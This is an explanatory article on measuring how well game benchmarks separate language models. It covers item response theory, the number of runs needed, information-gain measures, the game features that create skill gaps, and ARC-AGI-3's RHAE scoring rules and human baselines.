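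The fitted value of $a$ can be negative, which means that weaker programs win more often than stronger ones. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo regard this as a warning that something is wrong with the item. The ratio $D$ would not reveal the problem, because it depends only on how far apart the scores are, not on which programs score higher.

Researchers have fitted the same model to language models' results, mostly on sets of questions. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), discrimination varied about tenfold among the prompts within every benchmark tested. As with games, harder exam material is not always more informative. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) compared subjects in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. College mathematics, abstract algebra and high school mathematics were relatively difficult but had the lowest average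 discrimination, while high school government and politics was among the subjects with the highest.

The same paper points out that the estimate of $b$ becomes unstable when $a$ is close to zero. If the chance of winning hardly changes with ability, a small change in the results can greatly shift the estimated ability at which that chance reaches 50%. A ranking of games by fitted difficulty may therefore put a game at the top because it is mostly luck.

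The statistical model also needs results from many language models. It has two unknowns for every game and one for every language model, so six games and nine language models would mean estimating 21 numbers from 54 win rates, many of them zero. It further assumes a single kind of ability, which is doubtful for games as varied as Tetris and Ace Attorney.

### How many runs a noisy game needs

To compare two models' average scores, each model needs approximately

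$$n = \frac{2(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ is the difference the tester wants to detect. The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution and set how often the test may go wrong. A test at the 5% level reports a difference between two equally good models one time in twenty, which makes the first value 1.96. A test with 80% power finds a real difference of size $\delta$ four times in five, which makes the second 0.84.

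Suppose that 2048 scores, in ordinary points, have a standard deviation of 1,000 and that two models really differ by 300. Then

$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.80^2 \times 1000^2}{300^2} \approx 175$$

Each model would have to play about 175 games. These figures are illustrative, but the standard deviation is realistic for a fairly strong model from spring 2025. In *LMGAME-BENCH*, o4-mini with the harness on had standard deviations of 1,096 and 963 under two prompts. Weaker models had lower standard deviations, typically about 500.

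That benchmark ran most models three times, and o1 and o3 mostly once, because of the cost. With three runs each and a standard deviation of 1,000, two models would have to differ by about 3,000 points for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The top five models' 2048 scores on the undated *LMGAME-BENCH* leaderboard span about that range. The leaderboard lists Grok 4 at 4,651 and o4-mini at 4,432, with no spread for either score. Confirming a real difference of 219 points would take more than 300 games per model.

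Small numbers of runs can also mislead researchers about their own methods. *LMGAME-BENCH* tested three models on 2048 with two prompts, and the models' scores differed between prompts by 752, 389 and 219 points. After automatic optimisation of both prompts, the gaps fell to 469, 142 and 145, which the paper presents as evidence that the optimiser makes scores less sensitive to wording. But with three runs per prompt and the published standard deviations, chance alone would produce average gaps of about 670, 450 and 320 before optimisation and 510, 200 and 250 after it. All six observed gaps are about that size, so these runs can't show that the optimiser works, though it may well do so. The paper calls its analysis of the harness preliminary because of the tiny samples, and the same warning should apply to its prompt comparison.

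Other benchmarks play more games, but still far fewer than 175. With 25 plays per game, Li and colleagues can reliably separate two models with win rates near 50% only if those rates differ by about 40 percentage points. That many plays is enough to separate Gemini 3 Flash from o3-mini on Escape (96% against 44%), but far too few on Zelda (76% against 72%). *Orak* (2025) evaluated an agent on Street Fighter III over 30 episodes, but played only three games per pair when it matched models against each other. Game Arena is an exception, with 20,000 poker hands per pair.

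A benchmark can spread its plays over many games instead. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had each model play 126 games 30 times each, or 3,780 plays per model. Average win rates, with 95% intervals, were 36.3% (±6.0) for o1, 32.5% (±5.1) for DeepSeek-R1 and 31.1% (±5.7) for o3-mini. Four models that do not reason at length before answering averaged between 7% and 10%. The test clearly separated the reasoning models from the other four but couldn't reliably rank the three reasoning models.

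Those intervals are surprisingly wide. If luck within each game were the only source of error, 3,780 plays would give o1 an interval of about ±1.5 points. The rest presumably comes from variation in a model's win rate between games, so a different set of 126 games could have produced a noticeably different average. Playing the same games more often would not reduce that uncertainty, but comparing two models game by game would remove some of it, because both face the same easy and hard games.

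### Relative algorithm performance profiles

Game researchers studied discriminative power before language models could play games, partly for a different purpose. Nielsen, Barros and colleagues (2015), in *General Video Game Evaluation Using Relative Algorithm Performance Profiles*, wanted a computer to invent arcade games, so they needed an automatic way to tell good games from bad ones. They reasoned that a good game rewards skill, so strong programs should do much better at it than weak ones. A game's relative algorithm performance profile shows this gap, because it is the set of results that several programs of different strength get on that game.

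They used seven programs. The strongest, Explorer, simulated future moves and preferred places it had not yet visited. Another used Monte Carlo tree search, a general method that tries out many possible continuations and favours those that turn out well. At the other end, one program pressed random buttons and one did nothing at all. The programs played human-designed games from the GVGAI collection, altered copies of those games in which some rules had changed at random, and games with entirely random rules. The average win rates of four of the programs were:

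| Games | Explorer | Tree search | Random | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 designed by people | 44.7% | 24.9% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 146 altered copies | 30.6% | 15.1% | 10.8% | 9.6% |
| 65 with random rules | 25.7% | 27.7% | 21.1% | 18.5% |

Explorer's lead over the program that did nothing was 39 points on designed games, 21 on altered ones and 7 on random ones, which supports the hypothesis. But two choices in the experiment favored the hypothesis. The researchers first dropped two designed games on which all the programs scored about the same or only one could score at all, and such games would have counted against it. They also wrote Explorer specifically for arcade games of this type. The tree search program was not written for them, and its lead over doing nothing shrinks less, from 19 points to 9.

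In a follow-up, *Towards generating arcade game rules with VGDL*, the same team turned the profile into a score that guided the computer's search for new games. The main ingredient was the relative difference between a strong program and the one that did nothing,

$$RD = \left|\frac{x - y}{\max(x, y)}\right|$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the two programs' average scores or win rates. The score also penalised games that a program could win almost immediately or could never lose. Many of the resulting games had high scores but were poor, and in some the outcome depended partly or wholly on luck. Such games should have been the first to go. The researchers blamed the small number of plays, six per program.

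They were probably right, and the formula made the problem worse. If one program wins once in six plays and the other never wins, $RD$ is already 1, the highest possible value, so one lucky win counts as much as six. Searching through many candidate games also tends to select those with lucky results. In a game decided by a coin toss, the stronger program would lead by at least three wins out of six about one time in fourteen, so a search that tests hundreds of games will find many that only appear to test skill.

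### The information-gain measure

*A Continuous Information Gain Measure to Find the Most Discriminatory Problems* (Stephenson, Levine and colleagues, 2018) presents a measure that takes the noise into account. The measure is how much an unknown program's average result on a game helps to identify the program.

Suppose there are $N$ programs, and program $i$ has average result $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ on the game. If the reported result is $\mu_i$, the probability that it came from program $j$ is approximately

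$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{f(\mu_i;\ \mu_j,\ \sigma_i + \sigma_j)}{\sum_k f(\mu_i;\ \mu_k,\ \sigma_i + \sigma_k)}$$

where $f(x;\ \mu,\ s)$ is the height at $x$ of a normal curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The information gain, in bits, is the uncertainty before the result minus the average uncertainty after it:

$$I = \log_2 N + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_j p(j \mid i)\log_2 p(j \mid i)$$

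One bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities. If two programs average 0.1 and 0.9 on a game, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, the result identifies the program almost perfectly, and the information gain is 0.996 bits. If they average 0.49 and 0.50 with the same standard deviation, the gain is practically zero.

The team applied this to 27 programs and 108 GVGAI games, using nearly four million plays, or about 1,370 per program on each game. Based on both win rates and scores, Freeway was the most informative game at 1.89 bits, followed by Invest at 1.62 and Intersection at 1.59. Identifying one of 27 programs with certainty takes $\log_2 27$, or 4.75 bits.

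No program ever won Invest, so its win rate carried no information, but its scores were more informative than those of any other game. A game that nobody can win may still separate players well if its score records how far they got.

The measure can also be used to choose a small test set, by starting with the most informative game and repeatedly adding the one that contributes the most new information. Freeway and Invest together gave 3.08 bits, four games gave 4.23 and ten gave 4.68, nearly the maximum. Intersection ranked third on its own but was not among the ten, probably because it is so similar to Freeway. This is an advantage over ranking games by $D$, which could select ten games that all test the same thing.

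However, a game can identify programs well without measuring their ability. If weak programs reliably beat strong ones on a game, its results would help identify the programs, so it would have a high information gain, but the item response model would give it a negative $a$. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has a different aim from item response theory. They also found that choosing suitable games could make nearly any of their programs the winner, so a selection that separates programs well is not necessarily fair. They call the search for the "true" set of most discriminatory games meaningless, because the answer depends on which programs take part.

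### Use with language models

Nobody appears to have calculated either measure for language models playing games. Li and colleagues used six games from the same collection, including Boulderdash, but chose them for variety and difficulty, as measured by how often a single model, GPT-4o-mini, won.

The filter that Verma and colleagues used is the closest thing to a performance profile. OpenAI's o1 wrote 1,000 two-player games, and the team trained a program on each by having it play against itself, saving four versions along the way. If no version beat another more than 80% of the time, they dropped the game. After this and several technical checks, 126 games remained. The filter was meant to ensure that every opponent could be beaten, but it also favours games that reward skill.

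This filter may be weak. The paper's description suggests that each pair of versions played only six matches, in which case five wins were enough to pass. There are six pairs, so a game decided by coin tosses would pass about three times in four. The filter also compares trained programs, and a game that separates those may not separate language models, as Boulderdash shows.

Cost is probably one reason the more demanding measure has not spread. Stephenson and colleagues' programs had 40 milliseconds per move. Verma and colleagues paid $2,547 for o1's 3,780 plays, or about 67 cents each. At that price, four million plays would cost about $2.7 million. A study of twenty models and thirty games would need far fewer, but 175 plays of each game by each model would still total 105,000 and cost about $70,000. The ratio $D$ adds no cost if benchmarks publish the spread between runs next to each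 average.

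## Features of a game that separate strong players from weak ones

The ratio $D$ shows whether a game separated a group of models. A few features of the game's design explain much of why it did or didn't. Several of these features widen the gap between players up to a point, but increasing them further closes it again.

### Irreversible moves

In some games a player can recover from a mistake, and in others one wrong move loses. *LMGAME-BENCH* calls this fault tolerance and describes Sokoban's as especially low. This small level, in the same notation as before, illustrates the effect:

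```
######
#_P__#
#_X__#
#__#O#
######
```

A player who looks one move ahead picks whichever move leaves the box nearest the target. Up does nothing, Left and Right leave the box where it is, and Down pushes it one square closer, so the player chooses Down. That move loses the game, because the box now has a wall below it and another to its right, and no later push can move it.

A player who plans ahead starts with moves that bring the box no closer:

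1. Left, Down: the player walks round to the left side of the box.
2. Right, Right: the player pushes the box along the middle row until it is directly above the target.
3. Up, Right: the player walks round to the square above the box.
4. Down: the player pushes the box onto the target.

These seven moves are the shortest solution. A player who judges positions only by the box's distance from the target must look four moves ahead to prefer this route, because after three moves the box is only as close to the target as the losing push would put it. A player who also knows never to push a box into an empty corner needs to look only three moves ahead.

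Someone pressing keys at random, with no limit on moves, would solve this level about 13% of the time, while the one-step player never solves it. Over many levels the one-step player would presumably do better, since pushing a box towards its target is often right, but a test with only a few levels could rank the random player higher.

If players could take moves back, a player who plans ahead and one who considers only the next move might both finish the level, differing only in how many moves they used. *ARC-AGI-3* includes undo as a possible action. In games that allow it, a player can recover from a mistake in a few actions instead of losing the whole level.

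### The length of the plan

Longer plans give a weak player more chances to go wrong. If a player makes a fatal error with probability $p$ at each step, the chance of completing $n$ steps is $(1-p)^n$. For one player with an error rate of 1% and another with 3%, this gives:

| Steps | 1% error rate | 3% error rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 9 |
| 25 | 78% | 47% | 31 |
| 54 | 58% | 19% | 39 |
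| 100 | 37% | 5% | 32 |
| 400 | 2% | 0% | 2 |

The gap between the stronger and the weaker player is widest at about 54 steps. Beyond that, the stronger player starts to fail too, and at 400 steps the test hardly separates them.

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini et al., 2026) isolated the effect of solution length by reducing Sokoban to a corridor one square wide. The player starts at one end, the target is at the other, and the box lies between them, so the only solution is to keep moving in the same direction. The corridors ran from 5 to 100 squares. The model had to write out the whole solution in one reply, without seeing the board change, and one move too many or too few counted as failure. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B were accurate in short corridors but got worse once the solution needed more than about 25 moves. In longer corridors, accuracy fell rapidly and eventually reached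 zero. The fall came at different lengths for different models, so medium-length corridors separated them.

The paper interprets this as a limit on forward planning, which is doubtful because a corridor leaves nothing to plan. It also explains that a small chance of miscounting the map at each step compounds over the length of the corridor. Giving the models a planning program helped only modestly, which also suggests miscounting, since the models still had to describe the map to the program. In an ordinary game test, a model sees the new board after its moves and doesn't have to keep counting. The models also date from 2025, so the 25-move figure is weak evidence about the limits of current ones.

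Making a level longer is a crude way to make it harder. ARC Prize's designers treat a game that has one mechanic and only grows in size as badly designed.

### Luck and reflexes

Luck narrows the measured gap between players without changing their skill. The forum post *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth* illustrates this with two invented games that require exactly the same knowledge as chess. In deca-chess, the players play ten games of chess, and whoever wins more of them wins the match. In coin-chess, they toss a three-sided coin. One side makes the first player the winner, another makes the second player the winner, and the third means they play chess. If one player beats another in 60% of chess games, with no draws, that player would win about 73% of deca-chess matches, counting ties as half a win, but only 53% of coin-chess matches.

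Like coin-chess, 2048 involves luck, because every move brings a random tile. But a good run lasts for hundreds of moves, so much of the good and bad luck cancels out, as in deca-chess. It doesn't cancel out completely, because a badly placed tile on a crowded board can end the game, and one early error can leave the board crowded for a long time. Skill still matters a great deal. The best score in *LMGAME-BENCH*, by OpenAI's o1, was about seven times the score from random play.

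Reflexes separate strong human players from weak ones very well in Super Mario. If the game kept running while a language model thought, it would partly reward quick replies, and a model that thought longer about a jump would be more likely to die before making it. *LMGAME-BENCH* removes reflexes from the test by pausing the game, so it mainly tests how well models judge jump lengths, which they often got wrong. On the project's leaderboard, GPT-5 and the older, smaller o4-mini covered nearly the same average distance in Super Mario (1,432 and 1,448 units), although GPT-5 scored twice as high as o4-mini on Sokoban.

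### Hidden information and changing rules

Hidden information rewards players who can infer it from clues in the game. A strong poker player uses the bets to narrow down the opponent's likely cards, while a weak one plays as if every hand were equally likely. Poker still involves plenty of luck because the cards are shuffled. If a game gives no clues to what is hidden, players can only guess, and the hidden information only adds luck.

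Dark Hex separates hidden information from chance better than poker does. It is a board game with no dice or cards, in which players can't see each other's pieces. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) include both games in a set of ten for Game Arena. They chose the ten by formal properties of the rules, such as hidden information, chance and how far ahead a player has to plan. Five of the ten have hidden information.

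In the puzzle game Baba Is You, the rules are written on the board in words the player can push. While three blocks in a row read WALL IS STOP, nobody can walk through walls. Pushing one of those words out of line lets the player through. If the goal is inside a closed ring of walls, a player who considers only moves under the current rules will never reach it, however far ahead they look, but one who thinks to push the words may need only a few moves.

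A Baba Is You level that depends on one idea produces a sharp gap between players who have the idea and players who don't, with few in between. The gap may not last, because a model can read about the idea or learn it on an early level. A good set of levels therefore has to keep requiring new ideas. None of the six games in *LMGAME-BENCH* lets the player change the rules, as Baba Is You does.

### Frequent signs of progress

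A score that records progress can separate players who all fail to finish, as with Invest, the arcade game that no program won. *LMGAME-BENCH* distinguishes games like Super Mario, where progress is easy to measure, from games like Sokoban, where it isn't. A Sokoban player may have to move a box off its target to let another one past. In the level above, only one first move loses, and a score based on the box's distance from the target would rate that move highest.

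Games that award points frequently can also reward weak play. Random play in Tetris earns about 10 points, mostly from the single point for each piece dropped before the board fills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.7 and GPT-4o scored 14.0, but a model could reach either score without completing a row, so neither score necessarily shows partial success.

### Strategic depth

Most of these features affect what game designers call strategic depth. *Depth in Strategic Games*, by Lantz, Isaksen and colleagues, describes this as a game's capacity for "a ranked sequence of approximate solutions" and compares the sequence to a ladder with perfect play at the top. Each rung is a complete strategy that specifies when to search ahead, how to judge a position and which rules of thumb to use. Strategies on higher rungs are stronger but need more calculation, more working memory or longer instructions. A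 deep game has many rungs, so it can distinguish many levels of skill.

On this account, a game is shallow when its best available strategy is simple. That strategy may be pure search, where the player tries out continuations and no rule of thumb helps, or what the slides call "one weird trick". Deep games reward knowledge that shortens the search, as the rule about corners does in Sokoban. *Modern Techniques for Ancient Games* (2021) adds the opposite problem to shallowness, in which a game's useful strategies are all too hard to learn, and games with either problem cannot rank models.

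*Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) defines a game's depth as the length of the longest chain of players in which each beats the next at least 60% of the time. Its estimates are at least 40 for Go, 16 for chess, 8 for checkers and 4 for backgammon, but only 1 or 2 for poker. The figure for poker reflects luck as well as skill. The paper also points out that a game can have enormous depth without requiring any skill, as when the older player always wins.

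A chain also tends to grow when more players join. *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* (2023) avoids this by measuring the number of levels between an average pair of players instead of between the best and the worst. It calls this measure "depth of competition" because the measure depends on who is playing as well as the game.

Some games also have a skill ceiling low enough for strong players to reach. Four in a Row, which is in the Game Arena set, is a solved game in which the first player can always force a win. Two models that had both mastered it would each win when they moved first, so the game could no longer rank them.

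### Depth for people and depth for language models

Lantz and colleagues want a definition of depth that doesn't depend on the player's psychology. Stephenson, Perez-Liebana and colleagues (2019), in *Game Complexity vs Strategic Depth*, reply that nobody can call one game deeper than another without saying who is playing. One person may be good at long-term planning, another at judging probabilities and a third at bluffing, and the strengths of artificial players also vary with how they work.

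The results from language models support the reply. A Sokoban corridor has no depth for people, since anyone patient can walk to its end, but its length separated three reasoning models. Super Mario has many levels of skill among people but didn't separate eight models. The two views are compatible if the game has many skill levels and the models happen to be close together in skill. For a benchmark, though, only the skill levels near those of the tested models matter, and finding them requires testing models.

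Plomecka and colleagues had 15 AI researchers rate how much each Game Arena game demands each of six skills, including planning, spatial reasoning and working out what other players are thinking. The raters agreed fairly well (0.745 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), though some games had as few as three raters. Such ratings help benchmark designers avoid a set of games that all test the same thing, but they can't show that a language model meets those demands with the skills a person would use.

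### Which lmgame-Bench games spread the models

*LMGAME-BENCH* chose its games partly for "moderate or incremental difficulty", but some were much more useful than others. The table gives the results from May 2025 with the harness on. The last column counts the models whose average score was less than two standard deviations above random play, or was zero in the two games where random play never scores.

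| Game | Random play | Lowest model | Highest model | Not clearly better than random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 of 13 |
| Ace Attorney | 0 | 0 | 16 | 5 of 13 |
| Tetris | 10.2 | 10.3 | 42 | 3 of 13 |
| Candy Crush | 116.5 | 48 | 647 | 6 of 13 |
| 2048 (logarithmic score) | 100.4 | 105.2 | 128.9 | 8 of 13 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 987 | 855 | 3,445 | 7 of 10 |

Sokoban and Candy Crush, the games with the highest $D$, also separated the models most convincingly. Tetris separated them too, but its top two scores, 42 for o3 and 35 for o1, each came from a single run, and the other eleven models scored between 10 and 25. Ace Attorney scores ranged widely, but each model played only once, and some may have known the published script. In 2048 and Super Mario, most models scored near random play.

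The Super Mario count is uncertain because the paper's figures for random play are inconsistent. It lists an average of 987, but its effect sizes imply about 690 with a smaller spread. If the implied figures are right, only two of the ten models would fail to beat random play clearly, but the models would be no easier to tell apart from one another.

Without the harness, the models' scores were even closer together. All ten models that could play from screenshots scored within two standard deviations of random play on Candy Crush, and seven of the ten scored zero on Sokoban.

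The leaderboard's five highest-ranked models include two from summer 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4:

| Game | o3 | Grok 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 8 | 6.3 | 11 |
| Tetris | 42 | 125.7 | 84.3 |
| Candy Crush | 647 | 616.7 | 615.7 |
| 2048 (points) | 7,120 | 4,651 | 5,771 |

Tetris became the game on which the strongest models' scores differed most, perhaps because a good player can keep clearing rows for a long time. Candy Crush had separated the models well in May, but these three scored within about 5% of each other on it. Its limit of 50 moves may leave strong players little room to pull ahead. The top five include no model newer than GPT-5, so these scores don't show which games would still separate the models of late 2026. Those models would probably do much better at Sokoban, given GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3.

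### Ruling out wins by luck

A level that random play can solve lets weak models score points without skill. ARC Prize therefore tests its games with a program that chooses actions at random. It first runs the program for up to 50,000 steps to find levels that are easy to win by accident. In a second run of 1,000,000 steps, the program must not beat any level after the tutorial.

Even a million steps of random play can miss a lucky route. If an attempt lasts 100 steps, a million steps make 10,000 attempts, and a level that random play wins once in 10,000 attempts on average would still go unbeaten in about 37% of such runs. ARC Prize therefore also maps the level. A program starts from the opening position, tries every available action, and records each new position as a point and each action as an arrow between points. It merges routes that lead to the same position. The program can calculate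 the exact probability that random play wins if the map is complete, and bounds on that probability if it is not.

ARC Prize accepts a level only if random play would solve it no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Tutorial levels are exempt because they are meant to be easy and an occasional lucky win does little harm. In the public game ls20, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts. The 13% for the small Sokoban level above comes from the same kind of calculation and is about 1,300 times ARC Prize's limit.

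*LMGAME-BENCH* used 30 random games per title to set its baselines. This sample is enough to estimate an average score but not to rule out rare wins. If random play solves a level 5% of the time, 30 games would produce no wins about one time in five.

The ARC-AGI-3 limit covers only random play. A program that methodically tried every action in every new position might still win without working out the rules, although it would usually need far more actions than a person. An impossible level would pass the random-play test, so ARC Prize also has people play every game.

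## How scoring rules and human baselines change the result

A game benchmark reduces a whole playthrough to one number, and reasonable scoring rules can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Suppose a game has five levels and a typical person needs 10 actions on each. Model A finishes the first three levels in 10, 20 and 40 actions and never solves the fourth. Model B finishes all five but takes 40 actions on each.

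| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 0% | 100% |
| Levels completed | 60% | 100% |
| Levels completed, weighted | 40% | 100% |
| Efficiency | 35% | 25% |
| Efficiency, weighted | 18% | 25% |
| Squared efficiency, weighted | 11% | 6% |

Efficiency on a level is the person's number of actions divided by the model's, or zero if the model doesn't finish the level. The weighted rules count level 1 once, level 2 twice, and so on up to level 5. The last row is RHAE, the official score of ARC-AGI-3.

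Model B leads under the three rules that ignore the number of actions. The lead switches twice across the other three, so an advocate of either model could choose a reasonable rule that ranks that model first.

Real results differ by measure in the same way. On the day ARC-AGI-3 came out, the company Symbolica ran Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on the 25 public games with its own harness. According to Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the model finished 7 of the 25 games (28%) and 113 of the 182 levels (62%), and its RHAE under the launch rules was 36%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports results from a small competition scored on plain efficiency. One program completed 12 levels in 278,158 actions and scored 3.64%, while another, which often crashed, completed a single level in 79 actions and scored 3.70%.

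A suite can't simply average points from different games. The benchmark AI GameStore divides a model's points by the median human score and multiplies by 100, according to *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a harness that gives models a visual view of the game. A model that matches the median human score on a game gets 100. Without a cap, one game where a model earned ten times the human median would add more to its total than nine games where it matched the median.

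### The RHAE formula

Let $h_l$ be the human baseline for level $l$, in actions, and $a_l$ the number of actions the model took. The score for a completed level is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

and an unfinished level scores zero. If a game has $n$ levels and the model completes the first $k$, its score for the game is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

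The benchmark score is the average of $E$ over all games. Model A's level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, so its game score is $(1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 0.0625)/15$, or about 11%.

Every command that reaches the game counts as an action, but reasoning and tool calls do not. Restarting a level also counts, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out. A model that loses a level after 15 actions, restarts and then wins in 10 has used 26 actions, including the restart, and scores 15% against a baseline of 10. The count includes the actions a model takes to find out how the game works, which is what ARC Prize wants to measure.

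With a plain ratio, a model that needed twice as many actions as a person would score 50%. The technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, rejects this as too generous, so the benchmark squares the ratio, which lowers the score to 25%. The aim is to keep blind trial and error from scoring well. In a Hacker News thread on *ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet defended the formula as fairly standard because it follows Success weighted by Path Length, a measure from robot navigation. However, that measure uses the plain ratio, so it isn't a precedent for squaring.

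Squaring also widens the score gaps between models that need fewer than twice the human number of actions and narrows the gaps between models that need more, whose scores crowd together near the bottom. Two models that need 1 and 1.25 times the human number are 20 points apart on the plain ratio and 36 points apart after squaring. Two that need 4 and 5 times as many are 5 points apart before squaring and about 2 after. momom2, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, complains that the rule is most informative near human level, which is correct, and that it punishes sub-human play "quadratically for no reason", although ARC Prize did give a reason.

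Another commenter in the Hacker News thread objected that a score of 5% could mean nearly anything, which is close to true. A model that completes only the first level of every six-level game, at human pace, scores 4.8%. A model that completes every level of every game but takes 4.6 times as many actions as a human scores 4.7%. An efficiency score alone doesn't distinguish the two. The best reply in the thread was that the number of actions often matters in real life, since a patient would rather have a surgeon who needs one operation than one who needs ten. That justifies measuring efficiency, but a benchmark could still publish the share of levels completed alongside the efficiency score.

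The tutorial level has the least weight because a model may pass it by luck. The weights also reward improvement. If Model A had taken 40, 20 and 10 actions instead of 10, 20 and 40, it would have scored 24% instead of 11%.

ARC-AGI-3 caps the score for each level, which keeps one level from dominating the total. If people need 20 actions on a level and a model finds a loophole that takes 2, the squared ratio would give the model 10,000% for that level without a cap. The technical paper describes a maximum of 115% per level, but its formula puts the cap inside the square, as $\min(1.15,\ h/a)^2$, where $h$ and $a$ are the human and model action counts. That would allow 132%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the maximum as 1.15, and *VISTA*, which used the official scoring program, also writes the cap outside the square, so the error is in the paper's formula.

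If a model is far quicker than people on levels 1 to 4 of the five-level game and needs 20 actions on level 5, it scores 85% under the actual rule but would score 96.5% under the formula as printed.

The game cap limits a game's score to the weighted share of levels completed, so Model A can score at most 40%, however fast it plays. Without the cap, a model could make up for unfinished later levels by completing early ones quickly, because level scores can exceed 100%. *Witness* (2026), a puzzle benchmark that adopts the formula, notes that extra efficiency on one level can offset poor efficiency on another, but never an unsolved level.

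Because of the two caps, scores barely distinguish between the strongest models. ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra, with the Provider Adapter harness and its maximum reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the median person on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. It scored 98.6%, while a model that exactly matched the baseline on every level would have scored 100% with about twice as many actions. *VISTA* therefore reports total actions alongside RHAE so that readers can distinguish runs with equal scores.

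ARC Prize stops a model when it has used five times the baseline on a level, because testing a frontier model on the full set can cost tens of thousands of dollars. A level completed at that limit earns only 4%, so the technical paper calls the cutoff's effect on scores negligible.

That is true of the level itself, but levels come in order, and a model that runs out of actions on level 1 never reaches level 2. In the example, a model that would need 60 actions on the first level and 10 on each of the others would score about 94% without the cut-off and 0% with it. This may be rare, but it is plausible. ARC Prize observed that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics, and a slow start would lower the scores of such models the most.

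### A new baseline three weeks after launch

ARC Prize changed the scoring rules twice in five weeks. It added the square and the weights on 9 March 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Quickstart*, and launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the launch rules used the second-best human result as the baseline for each level and capped each level's score at 100%. On 14 April, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player and raised the cap to 115%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

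The median covers only people who completed the level. When an even number did, ARC Prize uses the slower of the two middle players, so the baseline is the third-best player whether four or five people finished. If the second-best player needed 8 actions and the median player 12, a model that took 12 would have scored 44% on that level in March and 100% in April.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for changing the scoring. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and that choice could rule out the shortest solution, so the second-best result partly reflected luck. Also, under the old cap, a player who beat the baseline by a wide margin on all but one level still scored below 100%. ARC Prize put the overall effect of the changes at about half a percentage point for both people and models.

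The effect may have been small partly because the new rule changes nothing on some levels. When only two or three people finish a level, the second-best player and the median player are the same person. This happened on the last level, which carries the most weight, in five of the 25 public games. In two of those five, only two people finished the last level, so the baseline is the slower player's action count.

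The models' ranking also changed after launch. The Decoder listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.37%, GPT-5.4 at 0.26% and Opus 4.6 at 0.25%, while the April version of the technical paper has Opus at 0.50%, Gemini at 0.40% and GPT-5.4 at 0.20%. The new rules can't fully explain this, because they can only raise the score of a given playthrough, and GPT-5.4's score fell. The ranking means little because the differences are small. Completing one tutorial at human pace in a six-level game adds 0.09 percentage points to the score on the 55 semi-private games, so Opus's gain equals about three tutorials.

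On the same day, ARC Prize also released new versions of fifteen public games. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) found that the total number of baseline actions was effectively unchanged in only two of them. Symbolica's 36% from March is therefore not comparable with a public-set score from May, even for the same model and harness.

Other researchers have reused the formula with their own baselines. *Witness* uses the average of successful plays by members of its own team who had not seen the rules. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) applies a similar score to a set of mazes, but replaces the human result with 70% of each maze's step budget, which it describes as "not a calibrated human baseline". A model that used the whole budget to solve a maze would still score 49%. The same RHAE score can therefore mean different things in different papers.

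### The human study

ARC Prize tested its games on members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. It did not select them for puzzle skill, and Chollet wrote in the Hacker News thread that many were unemployed or under-employed. ARC Prize paid them $115 to $140 for attending and $5 for every game they solved. Nobody told them the rules of a game or that the test was related to AI. Each person had one attempt at a game. They were prompted to stop after 20 minutes and had to stop after 30.

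The technical paper reports 486 participants, 414 candidate games and 2,893 attempts, although ARC Prize elsewhere gives 458 participants. Around ten people tried each game, though many public games had a few more players and one had 54. ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two players independently completed every level. It sent games that failed back to their developers for changes. The final benchmark has 135 games.

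ARC Prize excluded two groups in ways that slightly favour the human results. It counted a session as an attempt only if it lasted more than 30 actions, which leaves out anyone who pressed a few keys and gave up. It also excluded participants who rushed through games with little effort, apparently because they had misunderstood the payments. Both choices are defensible in a study of what people can do, but they make the results a less suitable estimate of how an ordinary visitor would perform.

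Requiring two solvers is also a fairly low bar. A game that only one person in ten could solve would still have two or more solvers among ten testers about 26% of the time. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* raised a similar doubt about the previous benchmark in the series. Few people would call a game easy if only one person in ten could solve it, but the technical paper describes the standard as "easy for humans".

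### Do people score 100%?

ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games. This is true by construction, because the benchmark excluded any game that people couldn't solve. The figure also describes people as a group. At least one person solved each game, but every individual could still have failed many of them.

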